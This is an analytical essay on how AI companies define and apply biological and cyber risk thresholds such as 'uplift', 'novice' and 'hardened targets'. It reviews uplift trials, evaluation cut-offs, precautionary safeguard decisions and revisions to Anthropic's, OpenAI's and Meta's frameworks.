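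A confidence interval is more useful than a verdict of "significant" or "not significant", because it shows how large the uplift could be. Hong and colleagues conclude from their pooled analysis that an average uplift above 2.6 times per task is unlikely. Anyone defining "meaningful" would have to decide whether an uplift of 2.6 times is acceptable.

### From one step to the whole chain

Making a weapon takes many steps, and most tests cover only one or a few of them. The chance of completing all the steps is the product of the chances at each step, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

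If a task has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all five is 3.1%. A model that raises one step to 90% produces a 40-point gain on a test of that step, but it raises the chance of completing the task by only 2.5 points, to 5.6%. Both probabilities increase by a factor of 1.8. A different model that raises every step from 50% to 60% produces only a 10-point gain on a test of any single step, but it raises the chance of completing the task to 7.8%, about 2.5 times the baseline. If novices can't do one of the steps even with the model, their chance of completing the task stays at zero however much the model helps with the other steps.

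*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory trial to find where people dropped out of one task, DNA assembly. The researchers, working for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, together with the research institute RAND, used chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The original trial had recorded 56 people in the model group as requesting the right DNA fragments but only 12 as completing the task, which made it look as if most of them had failed at the hands-on work.

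Many of the 56 had requested both correct and incorrect fragments, then used the incorrect ones. Of the 77 people in the group, 60 requested any materials, 33 used the correct fragments in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used a suitable assembly method. The 12 who succeeded were therefore 41% of the 29 who could have. Choosing fragments and methods requires no manual skill, and the models often gave bad advice about these choices. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

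If better advice had led all 60 people to make both choices correctly, and 41% of them had then succeeded in the laboratory, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is a rough guess, because the people who chose wrongly may also have been worse at the laboratory work. But it suggests that fixing one weak step can roughly double success at a whole task, and that a later trial with the same tasks might show much more uplift.

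Even success at every task in this trial would not amount to making a weapon. Participants didn't have to buy materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately, without using the product of one in the next. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that a successful participant could carry out the full project alone. The trial tested important parts of the process, but a threshold about "creating" a biological threat covers the whole process.

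### Meta's attempt to separate "uplift" from "enabling"

Meta's first framework used two descriptions of help to separate its High and Critical levels. Both referred to a threat scenario, Meta's term for a specific way that someone might bring about a catastrophe. A model was High if it provided "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling anyone to carry it out, and Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta would not release a High model and would stop developing a Critical one.

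Meta explained "significant uplift" as a model that "significantly enhances performance" on key capabilities or tasks, which repeats the undefined word. In a footnote, it admitted that the science of evaluation could not yet provide definitive quantitative metrics for uplift, so experts would assess it and senior decision-makers would approve their conclusion. Outsiders could not predict from the text which models Meta would withhold.

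"Uniquely enable" drew more criticism. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta’s Frontier AI Framework* (2025), an advocacy group's response from the same week, asked whether a model still "uniquely" enables an attack if another model could enable it too, or if a small group of human experts could do the same work. Meta did define the term in an appendix, where it means that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". That settles the question about other models, but the result is not reassuring. If two companies released equally dangerous models in the same week, an attacker could use either, so neither would be unique. The question about human experts is harder to answer, since it depends on whether the attackers could have recruited them.

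The Center for AI Policy also objected to a requirement in Meta's tests that "all of these enabling capabilities" be present before Meta asked whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario. For one laboratory scenario, Meta's examples were reproducing complete protocols for complex biological experiments and interpreting scientific data such as images. A model that wrote excellent protocols but couldn't interpret images would fail this check, even though a novice might use a different program to interpret the images.

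Meta had a reason for the requirement, since nobody can complete an attack if the model leaves an essential step impossible. The argument holds only if attackers can't get past that step in some other way. The objection applies mainly to the Critical level, because a model that helped a lot with one important step could still have counted as High.

Another early objection was that High and Critical barely differ. In the notation used above, High requires significant uplift, meaning that p1 is well above p0, and Critical requires that the model uniquely enable the outcome, meaning that p0 is about zero and p1 is not. But Meta's framework covered only outcomes that nobody could achieve with existing tools, so p0 was about zero for all of them. Any model that gave attackers a realistic chance of achieving one would therefore uniquely enable it and count as Critical.

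The best defence of the distinction is that "significant uplift" could refer to individual steps and "uniquely enable" to the scenario as a whole. A model that greatly improved someone's protocols but left them unable to produce the agent would then be High. This reading fits the text, but the boundary is still where p1 for the whole scenario stops being negligible, and Meta gave no number for that. A 3% chance of success might be negligible if one person tries but alarming if hundreds do.

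The second version of Meta's framework now uses "substantially contribute" at both levels, which differ mostly in when the danger arises. At High it comes from deploying the model, and at Critical continued development is enough. This distinction is clearer than one between two undefined amounts of help. Meta's account of its threat modelling also no longer includes the check that all the enabling capabilities are present, so the objection about helping with a single step is weaker. "Uniquely enable" remains as a second way to reach Critical, for models whose risk Meta can't mitigate in the planned deployment.

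"Substantially contribute" is probably broader than "uniquely enable", because several models, tools and people can all contribute to the same attack. But it is ambiguous about whether the contribution must make the attack more likely to succeed. A getaway driver contributes substantially to a robbery even if the robbers had another driver waiting. Similarly, a model might help a great deal with an attack that would have succeeded without it, so that p1 equals p0 and there is no uplift. Meta elsewhere describes its weapons thresholds in terms of "the level of uplift a model provides", so it presumably means a contribution that changes the attackers' chances.

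## Who counts as a "novice", an "expert" or a "moderately resourced" team?

An attacker's chances of success, with or without a model, depend on who the attacker is. A model may be useless to a literature student, very useful to a biology graduate and unnecessary for a professor of virology. The probabilities p0 and p1 are therefore undefined until someone specifies the attacker.

Companies classify attackers by different attributes. For known weapons, OpenAI and Anthropic classify them mainly by education, Meta by skill, and Google DeepMind by resources. Meta has one outcome for "low and moderate skill actors" and others for high-skill actors. On a plain reading, its threshold for known weapons covers a wealthy cult whose members never studied science, but not a skilled virologist working alone on a modest salary. Of the two, Google DeepMind's threshold covers only the virologist, because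 the cult has plenty of resources.

### What "basic" and "relevant" let in

The "basic relevant technical background" in OpenAI's definition and the "basic technical backgrounds" in Anthropic's, such as an undergraduate STEM degree, do not cover the same people, despite their similar wording.

| Person | OpenAI's "novice" | Anthropic's "basic technical backgrounds" |
|---|---|---|
| Biology graduate | Yes | Yes |
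| Physics graduate | Depends on "relevant" | Yes |
| Hospital laboratory technician without a degree | Yes | Probably, though the example is a degree |
| History graduate | No | No |
| Virologist with a PhD | Fits the definition, but not the word "novice" | Has more than a basic background |

The physics graduate is hard to classify under OpenAI's wording because someone can be good at reading technical papers without ever having handled living cells. Anthropic's example covers all of STEM, so a programmer with a computing degree qualifies even if they last studied biology at fifteen.

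OpenAI's definition of "novice" also sets a minimum level of expertise but no maximum. A senior virologist has the basic relevant background it requires, so only the word "novice", which the definition was supposed to explain, excludes such people.

OpenAI's definition of "novice" excludes people with no technical background, a restriction that is easy to overlook. Fortune (2025), for example, described "novice uplift" as help for people with "limited scientific knowledge", which is roughly what "novice" means in everyday English. Under OpenAI's definition, a model could cross the High threshold while remaining useless to a complete beginner.

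Anthropic includes groups as well as individuals. Five graduates in different subjects can divide the work and correct each other's mistakes, so they may need less help from a model than any one of them would alone. OpenAI's "anyone" suggests a single person, although its table describes the attackers as "non-state actors", which could be organisations.

Each reading of "novice" covers a different number of people with a different baseline success rate. In the invented example below, one person in every million tries to make a weapon.

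| Who counts as a novice | People covered | Success without and with the model | Rise | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology graduates with laboratory experience | 1 million | 4% and 10% | 6 points | 0.06 |
| All STEM graduates | 20 million | 1% and 3% | 2 points | 0.4 |
| Anyone who has taken a university science course | 100 million | 0.2% and 0.8% | 0.6 points | 0.6 |

The model is the same in every row. If "meaningful" help meant a rise of at least five points, the model would cross the threshold only under the narrowest reading, which also gives the fewest extra successes.

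Even when people agree on who counts as a novice, someone still has to decide how many novices a model must help to reach the threshold. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the company's 2025 framework, says it is unclear whether the High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or 100% of them. If 20 million people count as novices, 0.01% is 2,000 people. A company that applied the threshold to a typical novice would place a model that enabled only those 2,000 below it, though almost anyone would be alarmed if 2,000 more people could make a biological weapon.

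### The people who turn up

The people whom researchers recruit to test a model become the working definition of "novice". In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, 81% of the 153 participants were undergraduates. Half came from biological subjects, 32% from other STEM subjects, and 18% from the humanities or other fields. Those from biological subjects fit OpenAI's definition, those from other STEM subjects might, and most of the remaining 18% probably fit neither OpenAI's wording nor Anthropic's. Most participants also had not yet finished the kind of degree that Anthropic gives as its example. Hong and colleagues were not trying to match either framework, but the mismatch means that a company can't directly apply their result to its own threshold.

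Including participants whom a threshold does not cover can change whether a model is judged to meet it. Suppose that 18% of participants have no chance of success with or without the model, and that the model raises everyone else's chance from 10% to 20%. The trial would measure a rise of 8.2 points, from 8.2% to 16.4%. That is below the ten-point minimum that Amazon's researchers proposed for "material" uplift, even though the people the threshold covers gained exactly ten points.

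Gupta and colleagues screened participants unusually carefully, setting both a floor and a ceiling for who counts as a non-expert. They invited more than 7,000 people through professors, mailing lists and social media, and over 2,000 registered. They asked about degrees, coursework in the relevant fields and experience with language models, checked every registrant by hand, and assigned people to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear tasks according to what they knew. Sorting people by field gives "relevant" a practical meaning, since a trained chemist may still be a beginner in biology. They ended up with 527 usable teams.

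Terms such as "novice" and "expert" don't specify how skilled someone is at using language models. Two people with the same degree can get very different results from a model if one is better at questioning it and noticing its mistakes. Gupta and colleagues tried to spread prior experience evenly across their groups. Hong and colleagues gave every participant four hours of training with models before assigning them to groups, but an attacker might have far more practice than that, or none.

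Hong and colleagues also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post on them, to simulate a novice who learns without outside help. This design suits a threshold about a lone individual better than one about "individuals or groups", because a real group might include someone who can call a former classmate for help.

If recruits are less skilled than the people a threshold describes, a hard test may show no uplift because nearly everyone fails with or without the model. If they are more skilled, an easy test may show no uplift because nearly everyone succeeds anyway. More skilled recruits can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be if a beginner used it, since they can ignore its bad advice and act on the good. Because the direction of the error depends on the task's difficulty, a company can't ensure a cautious estimate just by choosing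 more or less skilled participants. Reporting results separately for each background would help, although small groups give imprecise results.

A trial of this size could not settle the 0.01% reading. If one novice in 10,000 could make a weapon with a model's help, a group of 77 people would have less than a 1% chance of including such a person.

### Experts, in frameworks and in tests

OpenAI does not define "expert" in its Critical threshold for novel biological threats. The word could refer to someone who has just finished a PhD or to one of the world's few best specialists. A model has to contribute much more to enable the recent graduate than the specialist. But the specialist might have succeeded without any help, in which case the model did not enable anything.

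It is less clear which tier covers help to experts who work on known weapons. OpenAI's governance framework places a model in the lowest tier if it "provides minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". It is unclear whether "minor" also applies to "lowers barriers". If it does, the tier covers only small amounts of help; otherwise, it includes any lowering of barriers for experts, however large. The middle and top tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds, so a model that saved a skilled biologist years of work on a known agent, but could neither guide a novice nor work alone, would not clearly fit either of them.

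The experts who take a test also define "expert" in practice. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, Anthropic treats a score of 0.221 on the Virology Capabilities Test as the mark of notable ability because the experts who took it averaged that score. Zhang and colleagues gave novices access to models, and those novices averaged 0.277 on a test of the same name, which is higher than the expert average. Few people would call them experts, which suggests that the test captures only part of what the word means.

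For novel weapons, Anthropic compares its models with 57 people assembled by Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company. They come from what Anthropic calls "the leading edge" of the American labour market for machine learning in biology, and they spent at most two to three hours on a sequence-design task. Anthropic considers a model's ability notable if its average score beats three quarters of the group, and sets a higher mark at the group's best score. The participants are probably strong, but the threshold refers to "world-leading specialists", and a few hours on one task show little about how someone would run a long project. Anthropic acknowledges part of this, calling the test a necessary but insufficient early indicator.

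### What Anthropic changed in May 2026

Anthropic has twice changed the actor in its threshold for more advanced weapons. The threshold, added in March 2025, originally covered models that could substantially uplift "moderately resourced state programs". In version 3.0, from February 2026, the example became "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". "Moderately" almost certainly means something different in the two versions, because a state programme that is moderately resourced by the standards of governments could easily spend more than a lavishly funded private team.

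In version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole threshold. Its main parts compare as follows.

| Part | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | "threat actors", for example "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" | "a well-resourced team", for example with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs | Clearer |
| Help | "significantly help" | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Clearer and narrower |
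| Baseline | None | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Clearer |
| Task | "create/obtain and deploy" | "end-to-end agent design and deployment" | Narrower |
| Harm | "far beyond" catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 | Broader |

The new actor is easier to picture, but it is hard to tell whether the threshold is now easier or harder to reach. A team with more money needs less help from the model, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But if the "experts" behind the old teams were more senior than recent PhDs, the model now has to supply more of the knowledge, which makes it harder to reach.

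The footnotes leave room for interpretation. "Millions" of dollars could mean two million or ninety million, and Anthropic doesn't suggest how many PhDs the team has or in which subjects. It presents the funding, the 2023 models and the "hundreds" of specialists as examples, so they don't set exact limits. The footnotes are still more specific than "moderately resourced" alone. Together with the non-novel threshold, they also describe three rising levels of ability (a STEM graduate, a recent PhD and one of a few hundred specialists), whereas OpenAI has only "novice" and "expert".

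The most important change is in the kind of help the model must provide. Under the old wording, a model could cross the threshold by making an expert-backed team much faster, but now it has to do work for which the team would otherwise need to recruit a specialist. A team that already employs one wouldn't need to recruit, so even a very large increase in its speed might not count.

Dropping "obtain" excludes theft and purchase, which makes sense for weapons that do not exist yet. The "end-to-end" requirement is more restrictive. A model that replaced the specialist during design but left the team stuck at a later stage would meet the first half of the threshold, replacing scarce expertise, but not the second, completing the project. Anthropic joins the two halves with "that is", as though they were equivalent.

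### Clarification or revision?

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic called the change "a clarification of the intent of our earlier threshold". It added that its past arguments that models had not crossed the old threshold would also work for the new one. In the policy's change log, Anthropic wrote that the update "revises" the threshold to better track the threat of concern.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that the new wording "revises" the threshold but rejected the term "clarification". He called the wording "a strictly harder threshold to pass" and another weakening of the policy. He also disputed its premise that scarce expertise is the primary barrier, arguing that many smaller barriers add up to a defence and that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-tier virologists. He did not think it obvious that a model must help from end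 to end to be dangerous.

Under the new wording, the threshold applies to work that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist. If Mowshowitz is right about second-tier virologists, a team may not need such a specialist, and a model could then make its project much easier without crossing the threshold.

The new threshold also requires less harm than the old one, however, so it is not strictly harder to cross. Suppose a model took the place of a specialist and let a well-funded team develop a weapon about as destructive as COVID-19. The model would cross the new threshold but not the old one, which required far more damage. Conversely, a model would cross only the old threshold if it greatly sped up a team that had its own specialist and was working towards a much more destructive weapon.

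Whether the new wording is a "clarification", as Anthropic says, depends on what Anthropic meant by the old wording, which outsiders can only infer. When it judged Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and stronger model, under the old wording, it cited weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgment and choosing between hypotheses. These are reasons to doubt that a model can replace a leading scientist, which is some evidence that Anthropic was already reading "significantly help" in roughly that way. They are weaker reasons to doubt that a model can help a team whose own experts supply the judgment. "Clarification" may accurately describe Anthropic's intent, but "revision" describes the change to the text better, because the old wording plainly covered forms of help that the new wording leaves out.

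The change probably didn't affect the result for Opus 4.8, since Anthropic considered it less capable than Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz also understood that Opus 4.8 did not fall between the two versions of the threshold. A later model might fall between them. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 might save even experts substantial time, and that it was uncertain how much the model could speed up weapons work by people who already have the expertise. Under the old wording, that uncertainty would have been directly relevant to whether a model had crossed the threshold.

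## How were the biological thresholds applied to real models?

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under its ASL-3 safeguards. These were required for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it. Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 could do this. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explained that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on key tests, so the company "could not rule out the need" for the safeguards.

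Anthropic had partly made this decision in advance. After testing Sonnet 3.7, it expected later models to come near the threshold, and it decided to apply the safeguards to its next most advanced model even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. It wanted to be ready in time and to gain practice.

The report contains two versions of the threshold. In the main text, attackers use the model to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, but in a footnote the model helps with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one. The choice between "and" and "or" matters for Opus 4. Biosecurity staff from the consultancy Deloitte questioned the model over three days. According to Anthropic's system card, they noted substantially increased risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon, but also critical errors that would have stopped many attackers. These findings suggest that Opus 4 had crossed the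 threshold if help with a single stage is enough, but probably had not if attackers must get as far as deployment.

### The acquisition trial

Anthropic also ran its own uplift trial, which was unusual at the time. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one trial at Anthropic and none at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a bioweapon. Anthropic hired them through two contracting firms, and each group had 8 to 10 people. The control group could use only basic internet resources, and the other groups could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps.

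Anthropic set numerical cut-offs for the result, although its framework contains none for this threshold. Its analysis suggested that an uplift of five times or more would create significant additional risk, while 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide than real attempts, but used similar cut-offs for the trial to be cautious.

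The control group's plans scored 25% on average. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, scored 42%, and people using Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Opus 4's uplift was within the range Anthropic had called acceptable, but the company judged it "sufficiently close" to the limit that it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

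The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans would have produced only a fourfold uplift, and no model could have shown the fivefold increase that Anthropic associated with significant additional risk. A trial like this can help show that a model has not crossed a threshold, but showing by this measure that a model has crossed it would require a harder task or a weaker control group.

The ratio also differs from p1/p0 because it compares scores for written plans rather than probabilities of success. All the participants' plans contained critical failures. If one critical failure is enough to ruin a plan, none of the plans would have worked, with or without a model's help. A better plan that still fails may be a warning about what the next model could enable, but on a strict reading it doesn't raise the attacker's chance of success.

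### Different tests, different answers

The trial was one of several tests for the ASL-3 threshold, and most of the others had cut-offs too.

| Test | Anthropic's cut-off | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition plans | Acceptable up to 2.8 times; significant additional risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the threshold out; above 80% rules it in | 83% | 55% |
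| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% | 63.5% |
| Virology questions with images | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Questions about bioweapons | At least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Designing DNA that evades screening | A workable design that evades several screening methods | Not met | Not met |

The results for Opus 4 were mixed. Its score on the first virology task was high enough to count as evidence that it had crossed the threshold, but its acquisition result was in the acceptable range. On the bioweapons questions, it scored far below the cut-off and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic considered these questions unreliable because people had to grade the answers, and it could no longer learn much from the image questions because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them.

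Anthropic weighed the results together, and none of the cut-offs was decisive. It had no numerical cut-off for Deloitte's interviews. Instead, it asked the experts whether releasing the model without ASL-3 safeguards would "meaningfully increase" the risk, which replaced one term of degree with another.

Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks, where Anthropic's own rules called for additional evaluation, and it beat the experts on the image questions. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. The trial and Deloitte's interviews support that conclusion, but evidently Anthropic could rule the threshold out even when a model did not fall below every lower cut-off.

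### What does ruling out require?

A model is ordinarily treated as below a threshold until someone shows that it has crossed it. Anthropic reversed this burden of proof, so when it is unclear whether a model has crossed the threshold, the stronger safeguards apply until the model is shown to be safely below. People can agree that a model's status is unclear, and so that the safeguards apply, even if they disagree about what a vague word like "significant" means.

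The rule has some basis in the text of Anthropic's framework. Under version 2.2, then in force, Anthropic could release a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed the ASL-3 safeguards. For models in between, Anthropic's announcement, *Activating ASL3 protections*, says the policy requires stronger safeguards if the company has not yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below a threshold.

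Later in the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the policy "allows" it to err on the side of caution. This wording makes the safeguards for Opus 4 a choice rather than an obligation, as the earlier description had it. The earlier description seems more accurate, because once Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, its policy permitted release only with the safeguards.

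However, "sufficiently far" is also undefined, and it depends on the wording it was supposed to make less important, because nobody can measure how far a model is below "significantly help" without some idea of where "significantly" begins. Anthropic tried to define that point for the trial with the 2.8 limit, but it did not specify how far below the limit a result had to be. It considered 2.53 too close, but not 1.70.

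One could require the whole margin of error to lie below the limit of 2.8 times. Anthropic reported a score of 63% plus or minus 13 points for Opus 4. Compared with a control score of exactly 25%, that is an uplift of 2.0 to 3.0 times, which includes the limit. Sonnet 4 scored 42% plus or minus 11 points, an uplift of 1.2 to 2.1 times, which is entirely below it. This test matches Anthropic's two decisions if the control score is treated as exact, but that score also had a margin of 13 points. If the true control score were 12%, Sonnet 4's uplift could be as high as 4.4 times, and the trial would not rule out the threshold for either model. Such a combination is unlikely, but "ruling out" leaves open how unlikely it must be before a company may ignore it.

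Anthropic still described its practice in these terms in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (September 2025), which said that the company applied its classifiers to models whose potential to "meaningfully uplift" attackers it could not rule out. Only the Opus 4 family fell into that category. Anthropic also described a small laboratory trial from 2024, in which eight participants did basic biology and it saw no evidence of uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. With so few people and such easy tasks, the trial could not show whether a model had crossed the threshold, and Anthropic more or less acknowledged this when it went on to co-sponsor a larger study.

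### OpenAI's first High model in biology

Two months after Anthropic, OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse websites and run programs. In its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the company wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, but that it would treat the launch as High as a precaution. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, a commentary on the launch, pointed out that this was the first time OpenAI had relied on its safeguards, and not just on a lack of dangerous capabilities, to argue that a system was safe.

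The system card describes "severe biological harm" as part of "our defined threshold", but the threshold in the Preparedness Framework refers to enabling novices to create "known biological or chemical threats". Elsewhere in the card, the threshold covers novices who "acquire or create and deploy" known biological threats. Only this last version covers help with stealing a pathogen. OpenAI also put safeguards in place against the model helping experts make known weapons, a scenario outside the High threshold.

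The test results do not show an obvious jump. The agent did no better than earlier models on virology troubleshooting questions. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio, an outside tester, found that it performed at roughly the level of o3, OpenAI's model from that spring, except on tasks that required finding and combining many sources. The agent answered four of ten very hard questions of that kind correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3.

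Seven biosecurity experts each spent three to five hours with a version of the agent that did not refuse requests. They saw substantial potential for uplift, particularly for graduate students and for researchers with laboratory experience. An undergraduate with some knowledge of biology would still need practical skills and judgement, and the model's mistakes could set even a semi-experienced person back by months. The people who stood to gain most were therefore at or beyond the upper end of OpenAI's definition of "novice".

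OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High because its earlier models had been "on the cusp" and it reasoned that a series of seemingly minor gains can carry a model across a threshold. Anthropic had already warned of a "frog-boiling effect" in one of its tests for more advanced weapons. The test had no clear passing score, so Anthropic compared each model with the previous one, and a model can cross a line gradually without any single comparison looking alarming. OpenAI's reasoning takes gradual gains into account, but it does not explain why the line fell between o3 and ChatGPT agent rather than one model earlier or later.

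The framework would have allowed OpenAI to give a more specific reason. It provides for "indicative thresholds", scores that the company chooses in advance as signs that a model may have crossed a capability threshold. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI compared the biology results with the scores of human experts but did not give an indicative threshold for any of them. The framework leaves the final determination to "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The options it lists for the company's Safety Advisory Group are to find that a model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for more research. It does not include the precautionary rule that OpenAI followed in practice, which was to treat a model as High because nobody could rule out that it was. The closest provision commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross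 a threshold.

### A number for "significant", in a different test

OpenAI ran a trial with novices before the launch, but it tested the finished product with safeguards in place, so it measured how much help the safeguards let through rather than how capable the model was. Participants took two one-hour quizzes about producing anthrax and the poison abrin, one with ChatGPT agent and one without any language model. Those in the main round had backgrounds in STEM subjects other than biology, so not all of them clearly count as novices under the framework.

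| Quiz | Average without the agent | Average with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Abrin | 44.7% | 50.5% |
| Anthrax | 37.8% | 36.9% |

For this trial, OpenAI looked for an effect of at least 0.6 in Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. It found no sign of an effect that large, and later in the card it summarised the result as novices being "unable to gain significant uplift".

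"Significant" here means at least 0.6 of the typical spread. The anthrax scores hardly differ, but for the abrin quiz, a rough calculation from the margins of error that OpenAI reported puts the agent's effect between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 15. Many people would call a 15-point gain in knowledge of how to make a poison significant. OpenAI has not proposed using 0.6 for the High threshold, and it would need a good argument to do so, because people can score much higher on a quiz without becoming able to make anything.

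OpenAI used the same precautionary sentence in *GPT-5*, the system card for its next major model. A year later, in *GPT-5.6 August update* (2026), it was still "treating" new models as High in biology, including ones for everyday use in ChatGPT. Anthropic has used similar language for known weapons. In June 2026, it wrote of Claude Mythos 5 that it would "treat the model as having" the relevant capabilities. The companies had adopted precautionary treatment as a temporary measure while they gathered evidence, and they were still using it more than a year later.

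### Anthropic's explanation in 2026

When Anthropic activated ASL-3, it planned to keep evaluating Opus 4 and to remove the safeguards if the model was below the threshold. By February 2026, it had still not settled whether the model was. That month, it published version 3.0 of its policy and conceded that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. AiNews' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports, external review* reported that the company described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models seemed to approach thresholds without clearly crossing them.

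The company blamed slow and inconclusive evidence more than the wording. The Opus 4 results fit this, since even the main trial could not have produced a result that reached its upper cut-off.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise these policies and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, gave a broader explanation in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), written in a personal capacity. He described a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that risk is low but cannot yet make a convincing case that it is high. Anthropic had been in this zone since May 2025. Karnofsky concluded that it had been a mistake to imagine a single "risk line", because it would have to come early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act.

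If he is right, a better definition of "significantly help" would not have been enough. A precise threshold at the lower edge of the grey zone would help with prevention but persuade few outsiders, and one at the upper edge would have the opposite problem. Two thresholds with different purposes might work better. Anthropic's cut-offs of 2.8 and five times had roughly this form, but they applied only to one trial.

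Karnofsky also wrote that Anthropic's risk assessment had felt "subject to distortive pressures" as the company prepared for the next level of safeguards. He saw no plausible way to meet the expected requirements in time without something like a pause in development. When a finding would have that consequence, an undefined degree term makes it easier to settle on the answer that avoids it, even for people trying to be honest.

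### Doubt about the higher threshold

By 2026, Anthropic's harder decisions were about novel weapons. Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April, was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the model's system card, the new process puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk.

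Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It said that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". This description matches much of the threshold's old wording, which Anthropic had replaced weeks earlier, in May. Mythos 5 may not have met the old requirement about the scale of harm, but it is the clearest candidate so far for a model whose status depended on the change in wording.

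In 2025, Anthropic treated Opus 4 as if it were above the lower threshold because it was unsure, but in 2026 it treated Mythos 5 as below the higher threshold despite similar uncertainty. The amount of doubt may have differed, since a judgement can be much less clear than before and still be fairly confident. But Anthropic didn't state its level of confidence in either case, so outsiders can't tell whether it applied the same standard.

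Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering events up to 15 July, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) noted. According to a news item on the investment platform Webull, the company rated the risks from both known and novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty about the novel ones, and did not conclude that its models could replace scarce experts. A low risk rating does not show whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because a very capable model with excellent safeguards and a mediocre model with none could both receive it.

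The report also estimates risk both in absolute terms and relative to a world in which other companies' models exist anyway, as Mowshowitz observed in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). This is again the choice between a fixed and a rising baseline, and publishing both estimates is better than picking one.

Anthropic also found that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, had not reached the novel-weapons threshold. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, found that Anthropic based most of its case on tests in which people judged the model's strategic advice, ideas and technical guidance. Those tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

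Three experts can easily miss an ability that a model shows only some of the time. Suppose that a model could replace a leading specialist in one project out of five, and that each expert tries a single project. The chance that all three see the model fail is about 51% (0.8³). With ten experts, it drops to about 11%. Anthropic's wording does not specify how often the model must succeed, so someone would still have to decide whether one project out of five is enough to cross the threshold.

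## What do cyber thresholds mean by "hardened" targets and "bottlenecks"?

It is easier to test whether a model can hack than whether it can help a novice build a biological weapon, because testers can safely let the model attack real software in a closed laboratory. But whether a successful break-in crosses a threshold depends on how well protected the software was, how important it is, and how much people helped the model.

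OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do without specifying an attacker, whereas the biology threshold refers to a "novice". Each level has one condition about whole attacks and another about flaws in software.

| Level | Whole attacks | Flaws in software |
|---|---|---|
| High | Automating "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | Automating "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" |
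| Critical | From only a high-level goal, "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" | Without human intervention, "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" |

An exploit is a working method of using a flaw to attack, and a hardened target has extra protection against attacks.

At both levels, OpenAI joins the conditions with "or", so a model only has to meet the easier one to cross the threshold. At High, the easier condition is probably the one about flaws, since a model might reliably find and exploit them but still be unable to run an attack from start to finish.

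The "or" also makes a threshold harder to rule out, because the company has to rule out both conditions. If a model has a 10% chance of meeting each condition, and the two are independent, it has a 19% chance of meeting at least one.

A model crosses the High threshold if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations including by" doing one of the two things in the table. "Including" normally introduces examples, so a model that removed a bottleneck in some other way should count too.

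### Results that would divide readers

OpenAI's framework does not define the phrases that decide most cases. The results below are invented.

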